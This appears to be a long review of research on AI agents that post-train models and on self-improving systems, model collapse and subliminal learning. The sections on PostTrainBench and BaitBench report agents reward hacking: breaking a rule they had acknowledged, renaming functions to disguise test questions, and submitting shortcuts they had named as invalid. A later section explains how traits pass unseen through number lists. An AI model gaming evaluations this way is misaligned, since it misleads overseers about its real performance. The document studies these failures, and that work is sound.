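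This penalty takes away everything the agent gained but nothing more, so an agent whose honest attempts have all failed, like Kimi K2.5 with Qwen3-1.7B, loses nothing if the judge catches it cheating.

*PostTrainBench-Lite*, a shorter version that OpenAI introduced in the system card for GPT-5.6, has the same weakness. It uses three base models, four tests and a limit of five hours. Each run earns

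`(trained − base) / (official − base)`,

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. If the base model scores 10% and the official one 70%, a trained model that scores 40% earns 0.5. A run that cheats earns 0, but so does an honest run that achieves nothing.

Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss violations and flag innocent runs. Reading the code is probably better at catching a script that loads the test directly than at catching paraphrased questions or a public dataset that happens to contain test problems. The judge also gave no verdict on API keys. Version 1.1 of PostTrainBench tightened the defences against reward hacking, and version 1.2 added rules for a separate judge of API use. A judge would have less to catch if the agent never had access to the final questions, which requires separating the evaluator from the agent.

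### Whether unclear instructions are to blame

The agents may have cheated because they misunderstood what people wanted. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested this by deleting the four PostTrainBench rules that ban specific cheats. On HumanEval, Claude cheated in four of five runs without those rules and in none of four runs with them. The researchers suspect that the agent took the shorter prompt to mean that it should get a high score by any means. On GSM8K, also without the rules, telling the agent to log its experiments reduced cheating from two of three runs to none of three. There were very few runs, and the HumanEval runs also differed in length and in the model being trained.

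The main experiment in *BaitBench* is much larger, and it undermines this explanation. Seven agents built prediction programs for small artificial datasets, each with a shortcut planted in it. In one task, every row belongs to some source, such as a particular device, and the value to predict is

`y = β·x + b + noise`.

The term β·x depends on the row's measurements, x, so a program can learn it. The offset b is a fixed number for each device, unrelated to the measurements. The same devices appear in the training data and the public test, so a program can score well by looking up each device's past values. This doesn't work on a hidden test with new devices.

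Language-model judges classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 54.0% in the half of the runs where the prompt explicitly warned against such shortcuts, compared with 60.2% without the warning. With the warning, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, but four of the seven agents showed no significant change. Having agents judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference, so the promising result from the small logging trial did not replicate.

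The 60.2% figure may include runs that broke no rules, because the basic instructions banned using the public test's answers but not looking up a device in the training data, and the judges could count ordinary overfitting as reward hacking. The 54.0% figure is more worrying because those agents had a warning. In the runs that both judges classed as reward hacking, six of the seven agents usually named the shortcut or questioned their method, but submitted the result anyway.

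Clear rules probably prevent some of the most blatant cheating, but ambiguous rules can't explain all of it. One agent acknowledged the rule about the API key and later broke it, and another disguised test questions by renaming functions. A clean record on one benchmark isn't much reassurance either. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no flags in PostTrainBench, but the judges in *BaitBench* classed 62.2% of its runs as reward hacking.

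### Giving agents workflows and data tools

Many failures in PostTrainBench are ordinary engineering mistakes, and people can prevent some of them by writing down how to do the work. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, gave agents written procedures and scripts for four parts of the job:

- For data, the agent has to inspect the test's format, then check its examples for errors, duplicates and leaked test questions.
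- For training, it has to use one fixed software package and do a small trial run before a full one.
- For evaluation, it has to look at 15 random answers and decide whether each main failure comes from the data, the training or the answer format.
- For planning and logging, it has to record every round and set a measurable goal for the next.

A trial run might have shown Opus 4.5 that its first plan for Gemma would take far longer than ten hours.

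With these procedures, GPT-5.4's score on PostTrainBench rose from 23.21% to 26.94%, and that of the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 12.13% to 19.58%. Yu and colleagues also tested removing one part at a time, using only Qwen3-4B as the student. The agent scored 32.6% with all the parts and 26.7% with none. Removing the data procedures lowered the score to 29.1%, but removing any one of the other three parts lowered it to between 20.2% and 24.1%, which is worse than having none. The parts may depend on one another. Chance may also play a role, because AIME has only 30 problems and is weighted so heavily that one problem moves a student's score by about 0.75 points.

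Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) concentrated on the data. Their tool, ANDES, lets an agent order synthetic examples without working out how to produce them. The agent describes a skill, the number of examples it wants and the answer format. ANDES then draws scenarios from a tree that starts with more than 1,000 of them, and a language model judges which ones suit the skill. ANDES draws more often from suitable topics in later rounds, and a language model adds new scenarios to heavily used topics. Other model calls write a question and answer for each scenario, criticise the answer, and either rewrite it or discard it if it is too poor to repair.

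ANDES also checks samples of the batch for questions that look different but require the same reasoning. It reports any repeated patterns to the agent, which can drop some examples and change its next order. The agent gets this feedback before any training, so it can correct a repetitive batch without first training a model on it.

The agent, GLM-4.7, scored 7.48% in a standard harness, about the same as the untrained base models. Zhao and colleagues' own harness raised this to 21.56%, and adding ANDES raised it to 33.39%. More than half of the total gain came from using a harness that could reliably complete the training process. The reports accounted for a smaller part of the gain. In a test on Qwen3-1.7B, the score was 30.39% with them and 26.80% without.

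*TrainExplorer* tries to stop agents from staying with their first strategy and from changing several things at once, two habits that limit their search. Before training, it lists possible strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers. In each round, it changes only one component of an earlier attempt so that it can compare the two results. Such comparisons were often impossible with RSIBench-Data's records. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, the system scored 39.02% and switched strategy 37.5% of the time. The same model in Claude Code scored 31.70% and switched 9.5% of the time.

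### RSI-Dojo: training models to do post-training

These tools improve only the harness. Gao and colleagues instead trained models to do post-training. They built RSI-Dojo, a collection of 281 practice tasks, each with a dataset and a working evaluation program. An automated system looked for datasets in recent conference papers and on the evaluation platform Inspect AI. It found 547 candidates and turned them into 315 working tasks, then removed those with unreliable scoring or little room to improve. A task stayed only if GPT-5-mini beat the untrained Qwen3-4B by at least ten points.

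Stronger models then attempted the tasks, with up to five hours for each. They used the AutoTrainess procedures and some extra advice, such as checking that the student stops writing when it should. Gao and colleagues discarded sessions with bad habits, signs of cheating or no measurable improvement in the student. This left 324 sessions, which they split into 1,240 training examples and used to fine-tune two Qwen models.

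| Agent | PostTrainBench before | PostTrainBench after | PostTrainBench-Lite before | PostTrainBench-Lite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.72 | 16.46 | 0.56 | 15.71 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.08 | 29.95 | 5.80 | 53.29 |

Before this training, the larger model completed at least one valid training run in 15 of the 28 combinations. Afterwards it did so in all 28, and its final student beat the base model in 26. In the same set-up, GPT-5.5 scored 27.80%, GLM-5.2 scored 29.52% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.36%. The trained model's small lead over GLM-5.2 could be chance, but a fairly small open model had clearly caught up with much larger ones on this task.

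Both filters contributed to the larger model's score on the Lite version, which was 30.66 when Gao and colleagues selected sessions only for good habits and 26.13 when they selected only for improved students. The sessions limited what the model learned. Few attempts at hard mathematics had produced an improvement, so the filters removed most of them, and the model scored zero on the Lite version's AIME tasks. No agent in the sessions used a larger model to teach the student, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in ten of its 28 runs, mostly on creative writing and medical conversations. PostTrainBench allows this if the larger model runs locally, so a higher score can partly reflect access to a good teacher.

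Gao and colleagues downloaded useful datasets in advance, including ones that other agents had used in published runs, which made finding data easier for all these agents than in the original benchmark. This doesn't affect the comparison of each model before and after training. It would matter more if the practice tasks overlapped with the seven tests. PostTrainBench also uses Inspect AI, and Gao and colleagues don't say whether they excluded the benchmark's tests from the pool.

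The larger model learned post-training from other models' sessions, and in its test runs it trained only much smaller models. Gao and colleagues have not yet had it train its own successor.

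## RSI-Env: a system that takes over its own improvement

In PostTrainBench and the other benchmarks above, the agent stays the same however much its student improves. In the November 2026 experiment reported in *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, a system revises itself, and the revised version carries out the next round of revision.

The starting system is Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that has already been post-trained, running in a deliberately minimal harness. The harness gives the model its task and the history so far, carries out one action, adds the result to the history and repeats. The model has a command line and a tool for summarising the history when it gets long.

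### What the system can change

Qu and colleagues write the system at round t as

`S_t = (θ_t, H_t, P_t; R)`.

Here θ_t is the model's weights and H_t is the harness. P_t is everything saved from earlier rounds, such as code, test results and a journal. R is the outside resources, such as the training service and network access. In each round, an "improver" studies the system, experiments in a sandbox and may submit new weights, a new harness or both. It can write its own training examples and choose between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

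In the Self runs, S_t improves itself, so a version accepted in round 3 makes the improvements in round 4. In the Teacher runs, a fixed outside agent improves S_t. Qu and colleagues used two such agents, both in Codex, one with GPT-5.6 Sol and one with GPT-6 Astra.

A program called the Host Controller runs outside the sandbox, where the improver can't edit it. It provides the training service, holds the evaluation questions and records every version. It also checks that each submission is valid and runs, but nothing more. For new weights, this means that the model loads and produces text. The controller measures the system's abilities separately and doesn't use the scores to accept or reject submissions.

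Every run had a budget of ten rounds of up to three hours each, and the improver could finish early.

### Three amounts of guidance

- **Open-General.** The prompt asks for a more capable system without losses in existing abilities. The improver decides what to work on and makes its own tests.
- **Capability-Directed.** The prompt names a broad goal: reasoning, use of knowledge, or "agentic" work with a command line and other tools. The improver still has to make its own tests.
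- **Benchmark-Guided.** The prompt names AIME 2026, SimpleQA (short factual questions) or Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the improver can request scores on it from the controller.

This makes seven tasks. Each of the three improvers ran once on each, for a total of 21 runs.

In the first two settings, the controller's benchmarks stay hidden from the improver, and no person reviews a change before it takes effect. The Self runs in these settings meet even the strict definition of a closed loop used by Chen and colleagues, who found very few systems that did. The final scores are also less biased than those in PostTrainBench, because nobody used them to plan the changes or pick a version.

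The table covers these 12 runs. H7/M0 means seven accepted changes to the harness and none to the model's weights. Terminal-Bench scores are the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts.

| Goal | Improver | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA | Final version | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 | H0/M0 | |
| None stated | Self | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 | H1/M0 | 28.95 |
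| None stated | Sol | 60.6 | 36.7 | 9.0 | 81.0 | H10/M0 | 1.27 |
| None stated | Astra | 70.7 | 60.0 | 11.2 | 79.8 | H4/M0 | 6.97 |
| Reasoning | Self | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 | H1/M1 | 25.57 |
| Reasoning | Sol | 58.6 | 56.7 | 6.7 | 81.6 | H10/M0 | 1.19 |
| Reasoning | Astra | 68.7 | 46.7 | 10.1 | 78.6 | H3/M0 | 3.91 |
| Agentic | Self | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 | H7/M0 | 24.90 |
| Agentic | Sol | 54.5 | 53.3 | 7.9 | 84.6 | H10/M0 | 1.22 |
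| Agentic | Astra | 66.2 | 53.3 | 9.0 | 82.6 | H7/M0 | 4.04 |
| Knowledge | Self | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 | H1/M1 | 27.79 |
| Knowledge | Sol | 56.6 | 53.3 | 13.5 | 86.6 | H8/M0 | 1.24 |
| Knowledge | Astra | 67.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 | 82.0 | H6/M0 | 4.88 |

### Gains and losses in the same runs

With no stated goal, the Self system rose from 65.2% to 73.2% on GPQA Diamond but fell from 82.0% to 77.2% on SimpleQA. With the knowledge goal, it rose to 88.0% on SimpleQA but fell to 53.0% on GPQA Diamond. All 12 systems scored below the starting system on at least one of the four tests, and 10 of them scored below it on Terminal-Bench.

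Some of these changes are tiny. The Self run with no stated goal solved one more of the 30 AIME problems, a gain of 3.3 points. The same run answered 16 more of the 198 GPQA questions correctly, and the knowledge run answered 30 more of the 500 SimpleQA questions correctly.

It's also unclear how many attempts each score is based on. Qu and colleagues describe the GPQA, AIME and SimpleQA scores as averages over three attempts at every question. But all 39 of those scores in the table correspond to a whole number of correct answers, and averages over three attempts would often give a fraction. The scores may instead come from one attempt per question, or from a rule that combines three attempts into one mark.

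If the scores come from one attempt at each question, the standard error of a change between two scores is about 13 points on AIME, just under 5 on GPQA and about 2.4 on SimpleQA. These figures are somewhat too high because both versions answered the same questions. The knowledge run's gain on SimpleQA and its loss on GPQA are each around two and a half times the standard error, so neither is likely to be luck. The two changes in the run with no stated goal are a little under twice the standard error. They are probably real, but a table with 48 comparisons will contain a few large changes by chance. Even the biggest AIME gain, five problems in the agentic run, could easily be luck.

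Every row also uses the same single measurement of the starting system as its baseline. If that system's Terminal-Bench score, 11 of 89 tasks, was high by chance, all 12 runs would look worse than they were.

### Harness changes and training

The GPQA gain achieved without a stated goal came from one change to the harness, and the model's weights stayed the same. Only two of the 12 runs, the Self runs with the reasoning and knowledge goals, trained the model. Neither teacher produced an accepted set of new weights in any of its four runs. Qu and colleagues don't say how many of the nine Benchmark-Guided runs trained the model. RSI-Env therefore provides evidence mainly about systems that rewrite their own harness, and little about systems that make their own training data.

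The minimal harness probably kept the model from using abilities it already had, which left a lot of room for improvement. Qwen, the model's developer, reports 89.2% on GPQA Diamond and 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in its own set-up, while the starting system in RSI-Env scored 65.2% and 12.4%. The scores aren't directly comparable because the set-ups differ, but the gap is very large. The best systems in RSI-Env closed only part of it, reaching 73.2% and 18.0%.

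*RSIGym* gives a clearer example of what a better harness can do. Claude Opus 5 read the logs of a different Qwen model and found that the harness stopped when an output was cut off, did not check claims that a task was finished, and shut down background programs that the task needed. Fixing these faults raised the model's Terminal-Bench score from 30.3% to 40.8% without any training.

Qu and colleagues describe the intermediate steps only for the knowledge run. The original system first changed its harness, which raised its SimpleQA score from 82.0% to 85.0%. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and fine-tuned the model on them, and the score rose to 88.0%. Forty-eight examples can't have taught the model many of the facts in a 500-question test, so the training more likely changed how it looks for answers or decides what to reply.

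The same model did worse as its own trainer in *RSIGym*. Qwen3.8-27B compared several candidates on six office and science tasks. The one it had trained on 472 examples scored 0.75, while the original weights scored 0.58. On all 37 tasks, however, the system it submitted scored 0.563, slightly below the original's 0.567. Six tasks were too few to show whether the change helped, and a system that has to make its own tests can easily repeat the mistake of relying on too few.

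### Accepting a worse version

RSI-Env prompted the improver to preserve the system's other abilities. But the controller accepted anything that ran, so only the improver's own tests could catch a loss in those abilities. If the improver didn't test an ability, a loss in it could pass into the next version.

The rule didn't protect the target ability either. In the Benchmark-Guided run on SimpleQA, the Self improver was instructed to improve performance on that benchmark and could ask for scores, yet accuracy fell from 82.0% to 65.6%, or 82 fewer correct answers out of 500.

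A loss can do more damage in a Self run than in a run with a fixed teacher, because the weakened system then has to do the improving. A fixed teacher stays the same even if its student gets worse. The final version from the knowledge run solved five Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 11 for the starting system. These tasks involve practical work on a command line, as does running experiments in the sandbox. If the run had continued, a system that was apparently worse at such work would have been in charge of it.

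Changes to the harness can also cause these losses. Sol never changed the model's weights in the 12 runs, but its harness changes lowered the GPQA score every time, by as much as 10.7 points. The controller keeps all accepted versions, so people can go back to an earlier one if they measure the right ability and notice the loss.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) recommends held-out evaluation, regression tests and a way to roll back changes. RSI-Env has held-out evaluation and stored versions but doesn't use either to block a bad update. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system, AIDE², which rewrites a research agent's code and keeps a rewrite only if the new agent scores higher on hidden data. In an eight-day run, it kept seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the final agent also beat the original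 on four outside benchmarks.

A hidden test protects only the abilities it covers, and noise can still let a worse version through. Once the test is used to choose which versions to keep, it is no longer a fair final test, which is why Srikanth and colleagues needed the outside benchmarks. Qu and colleagues avoided that problem by not using the scores to choose versions, but this let bad versions take over.

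### Self-improvement against a fixed teacher

A stronger outside model did not reliably produce larger improvements. Under the three capability goals, the Self system scored highest on GPQA for reasoning, Terminal-Bench for agentic work and SimpleQA for knowledge. But it led Astra's system by only one question on GPQA, and Sol's by only seven questions out of 500 on SimpleQA. With named benchmarks, the order was mixed. Self led on Terminal-Bench with 18.0%, against 13.5% for Sol and 6.7% for Astra, but Sol beat Self on AIME by 70.0% to 60.0%, and both outside models beat Self on SimpleQA.

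The two teachers differed from each other more consistently. Astra's system gained on GPQA in all four runs in the table, and Sol's lost in all four. In three of those runs, Sol made ten accepted changes in about 75 minutes, which left little time to test them. Astra took between four and seven hours, and Self took at least 24.

Those hours are a poor measure of effort, since Self used its tools 161 to 454 times per run and Astra 597 to 902 times. Still, Sol might have done much better if it had used more of its 30 hours. The results reflect how these agents chose to work under a shared limit, and they don't settle whether a stronger model makes a better teacher.

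### Whether better versions are better improvers

*RSIGym* follows a survey in distinguishing recursive self-improvement from recursive progress. In recursive self-improvement, accepted changes carry over into later rounds. Recursive progress also requires those changes to make the system better at producing further improvements.

RSI-Env meets the first condition. In the knowledge run, a system that had rewritten its harness then trained its own model, and its score rose again. But each step added 15 questions to the score, so either gain alone could be luck. Other chains were shorter or are harder to interpret. The Self system, which had no stated goal, accepted one change, then kept testing but accepted no others. The agentic run had seven accepted harness changes, but Qu and colleagues give only its final scores. No run in the table accepted new weights twice, so the experiment can't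 show whether the model would decline if repeatedly trained on its own output.

RSI-Env doesn't test the second condition. The original Qwen system might have written 48 equally good examples if it had remained the improver. Testing this would require a run in which it does so throughout. The teacher runs can't substitute for that comparison because the teachers had different models and harnesses and used their time differently.

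Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Hyperagents* for systems that rewrite their own code around a model with fixed weights. They ran each version five times. On the task of predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, the median test score was 0.71 when the improver could rewrite itself and 0.0 when it stayed unchanged.

They also measured the ability to improve separately. An improver gets 50 attempts to produce a better agent for a new task, and can't change itself during the test:

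`imp@50 = score of the best new agent − score of the starting agent`.

The new task was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Improvers that had developed on other tasks reached a median of 0.63, while the original improver reached 0.0. When the researchers transferred only the improving part of the program, it still reached 0.62, so almost all of the advantage came from that part.

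These results are unusually clear, but the starting agents scored zero because they gave their answers in the wrong format, and part of the original improver's failure was not fixing that. In longer runs of 200 attempts, where the improver could also keep changing itself, starting from a developed improver gave 0.64 and starting from the original gave 0.61. That difference was not statistically significant, so the developed improvers' early advantage may not last.

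Evidence from other systems is weaker. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes SpecRSI, in which an updated improver and the original worked on the same program. The updated improver raised its score by 6.9 points and the original by 5.7. Srikanth and colleagues had an agent discovered by AIDE² do further rewriting, and compared it with the human-designed agent that had discovered it. Over three runs each, the final scores averaged 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. They called the result inconclusive, and running enough repetitions to settle it would have been too expensive.

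## Faults that no single datapoint shows: lost variety and hidden traits

RSI-Env did not determine what happens to a model that trains repeatedly on its own output. Other studies, using simpler models, found that the data can lose variety from one generation to the next. Separate experiments show that a model can pass on a preference, such as a love of owls, through training data unrelated to it. In both cases each example can look fine, so someone reading the data one example at a time would probably approve all of it.

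### How rare cases disappear

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this loss of variety "model collapse". It develops over successive generations of models, each trained on data that the previous one produced. In early collapse, the models lose the rare cases in the original data. In late collapse, their output barely resembles that data and often has little variety left.

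Rare cases disappear first because a limited sample can miss them by chance. Suppose that one in every 1,000 sums in a human-written dataset has two carries in a row, and that a model learns this proportion perfectly. If it writes 1,000 new sums, the chance that none of them has a double carry is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, a model trained only on those sums won't write any double carries, so they will be permanently missing from the data for later models, even though every sum in the dataset is correct.

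Shumailov and colleagues show that in this idealised setting, with datasets of a fixed size, the process ends with only one kind of example left. The chance that each kind is the one left equals its share of the original data. Real models add further errors because they can't represent the data exactly and don't learn it perfectly.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens. If a word appears λ times in the original data, the chance that it is still in use after k generations is at least

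`1 − exp(−λ/k)`.

Under a more exact version of their formula, a word that appeared once has about a 16% chance of lasting ten generations, compared with about 82% for a word that appeared ten times. Common words are very unlikely to disappear for many generations.

### A bell curve that gets narrower

The same thing happens to the spread of a quantity that follows a bell curve. Let the original curve have variance σ². Each generation draws n numbers from the current curve, calculates their mean, x̄, and their variance,

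`v = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̄)²`,

and uses these two values for the next curve. On average, v comes out slightly too small. The mean squared distance of the numbers from the true mean is σ² on average. But the formula measures distances from x̄, which lies closer to the numbers because it is their own mean. The average squared gap between x̄ and the true mean is σ²/n, and v falls short by exactly that amount:

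`E[v] = σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n) σ²`.

After k generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^k times the original. With n = 100, it falls by 1% per generation, so about 37% remains after 100 generations.

Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. Shumailov and colleagues do this, as do Suresh and colleagues, and it keeps the expected variance constant. But the variance in any single run still eventually shrinks to zero, because it is multiplied by a random factor in each generation. These factors average 1, but equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. A few runs with very large variance keep the average constant while the variance in a typical run shrinks. With n = 100, the median variance after 100 generations is about 36% of the original.

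Suresh and colleagues found that the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples made per generation. A loop that made 100,000 examples per round would take about 100,000 rounds to collapse, and the loops in the earlier sections trained their students for a few dozen rounds at most. This is only partly reassuring, because a language model fits its data much less exactly than these formulas fit a bell curve.

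### Language models that learn from their predecessors

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia text, then gave it each block of 64 tokens and had it generate the next 64. They trained the next generation on the resulting synthetic dataset, which was as large as the original.

They measured performance by perplexity on real text, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real data had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations trained only on synthetic text still learned part of the task but lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The loss was minor when each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, although these models trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

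The decline was easy to see in the text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph about architecture, while the ninth generation after it wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the generations, the models lost real variety, writing more text to which the original model would have assigned a high probability. They also added mistakes, writing some text that the original model would almost never have produced.

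Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the loss of variety because it looks for the most probable continuation and so tends to leave out unusual ones. But they took the prompts in every generation from the original dataset, and this repeated exposure to real text probably slowed the loss.

### Keeping the old data

In these experiments, each new dataset mostly or entirely replaced the old one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that developers more often add new data to what they already have. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated as many new stories as the original collection contained, and the researchers then trained a new model either on those stories alone or on all the stories so far, including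 the originals.

When new stories replaced the old ones, the error on real test stories rose with every generation. It rose faster when the models sampled at a lower temperature, a setting that keeps them closer to their most likely words. When the stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. The larger size of the accumulated dataset doesn't fully explain this, because the error still rose, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old stories with a purely synthetic set as large as the accumulated one.

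A simple mathematical model explains the difference. Let E be the excess error of a straight-line model fitted to the real data, meaning the error that remains after subtracting unavoidable noise. If data are replaced, every generation adds a full new helping of error, and the total after n generations is n × E. If data accumulate, the newest batch in generation i is only 1/i of the dataset, so its random errors shift the fitted model only 1/i as far. The squared error it adds is therefore 1/i² as large, and the total is at most

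`(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E < (π²/6) × E`.

Since π²/6 is about 1.645, the excess error never rises by more than about 65%, however many generations follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) examines how widely this limit holds. If the dataset grows at the same rate but is purely synthetic, generation i adds E/i to the error instead, and that sum has no upper limit. This matches the experiment with the larger synthetic sets.

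*Context Collapse* (2026) finds a similar pattern for the bell curve. If each dataset replaces the last, the variance survives only if dataset size grows faster than linearly with the number of generations, but adding the same amount of data each generation is enough when the old data are kept.

Models can lose variety even when their error stays within a limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces, and the error kept rising slowly even with accumulated data. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce glasses and other accessories. The children's stories were also an easy test, because the "real" ones were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and were already fairly uniform.

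*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This finding and that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues can both be right, because they use different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that keeps getting worse. *Strong Model Collapse* uses a stricter test, counting a lasting disadvantage relative to a model trained on the same total amount of real data. Keeping the original data can stop the decline without making synthetic examples as good as real ones.

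Later theory has mostly supported the more hopeful result, with conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation prevents collapse even as the real share of the data shrinks to nothing, if each generation has enough samples. It also shows that collapse can happen arbitrarily fast despite accumulation in artificial cases that break those assumptions. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives an exact criterion for avoiding collapse in the case of the bell curve. Each generation inherits a fraction of the previous generation's error and adds some fresh noise, so whether collapse occurs depends on how quickly old errors fade.

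### Whether filters and outside checkers help

Most loops in this field filter their data, whereas Shumailov and colleagues trained on everything their models wrote. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that a checker from outside the loop, either a person or a better model, can prevent collapse, because each accepted or rejected example adds information that the student didn't have. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, a model that retrained on checked images still produced clear digits after 40 rounds, while one without a checker produced badly degraded ones.

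However, the mathematical analysis, again for a straight-line model, shows that after early gains the student drifts towards the checker's "knowledge center", or what the checker treats as correct. Unless the checker is perfectly reliable, the gains level off and can reverse. In loops like Self-Rewarding Language Models, the student grades its own output, so there is no outside checker.

A checker can also cause the loss of variety. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) examines organisations that have little data and judge synthetic examples by comparing them with it. For example, a small hospital might reject a realistic scan because none of its own patients has that disease. Such filters remove the variety that repeated training needs, so the models collapse. Something similar happened in RSI-Dojo, where filters that selected successful sessions removed most of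 the hard mathematics.

Filtering seems to work best alongside real data. In experiments on medical data, *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) found that selecting the better synthetic examples made the mixture more stable, even when only 25% of the data was real. For text, filtering also led to slightly more varied output than random mixing (output perplexity of 1.59 against 1.49). *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026), which studies several models trained on one another's output, also found that real data had a stabilising effect.

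A filter that judges examples separately can remove a bad example but can't supply a missing one. The calculator in the arithmetic loop would reject every wrong sum, but its checks wouldn't show that the double carries had gone. To find such gaps, someone has to compare the whole dataset with the range of cases it should cover. The batch reports from ANDES do part of this by warning the agent about repeated patterns.

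### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

The other fault is that training data can pass a hidden trait from one model to another, which comparing the mix of cases wouldn't reveal. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025, later published in *Nature*), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model a trait and had it write data unrelated to that trait, such as lists of random numbers. A second model trained on the numbers often acquired the trait.

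van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment with the original code. It works as follows:

1. The teacher receives a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, telling it that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
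2. The teacher continues 30,000 short lists of numbers, adding up to ten numbers between 0 and 999 to each.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. The student, a fresh copy of the same model without the system prompt, trains on these answers by supervised fine-tuning.
5. A control student trains in the same way on numbers from a copy of the model that never had the system prompt.
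6. Both students answer neutral questions about their favourite animal.

The control student is essential because training on thousands of number lists could change a model's answers regardless of what the teacher preferred. Only the difference between the two students shows that the trait passed from teacher to student.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. It also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the teacher generally tended towards harmful behaviour instead of having a favourite animal. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the animal result and extended it to politicians and actors. In the most striking case, the control student based on Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student whose teacher preferred Trump named him in about 78%.

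Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more sophisticated test might do better, but a person reading the lists could not tell them apart.

The effect is uneven, though. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, but less strongly than numbers. Some students also changed in ways that nobody had targeted. Qwen normally refused 20–25% of questions about politicians, but refused fewer after training on numbers from a teacher with a favourite politician.

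### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start with the same weights. According to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), a student that learns to imitate the teacher's outputs moves, under suitable conditions, in a direction aligned with the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

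A short calculation shows why. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how a small change in weights affects the outputs, which in this case are numbers. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. To reduce the squared difference, training moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

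`Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0`.

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's and usually moves them closer. The same weights also determine the student's answers about animals, so training it to write numbers like the teacher can also make its other answers more like the teacher's. If the two models started from different weights, the same change would have different effects in each, and the calculation would no longer hold.

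The theorem covers only small steps and doesn't predict how strongly a trait will pass. It also assumes that the trait is in the teacher's weights, whereas in the experiment above the trait comes from a system prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for that case. A system prompt has roughly the same effect as a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activity. Students trained on data from a steered teacher always learned the teacher's vector, but the vector didn't always change their answers about the trait. Two models with different internals would represent "owl" by different directions, which would explain why traits usually pass most strongly when the teacher and student are the same model.

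Tang and colleagues tested how much the teacher and student models must have in common for a preference to pass between them. They used families of small models whose developers had repeated the pretraining with different starting weights or with the same text in a different order. In each of many runs, they compared a student of a biased teacher with control students. The table counts the runs in which the student's preference was stronger than every control's. By chance alone, this would rarely happen in more than 5% of the runs in any row.

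| What teacher and student had in common | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither, and different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

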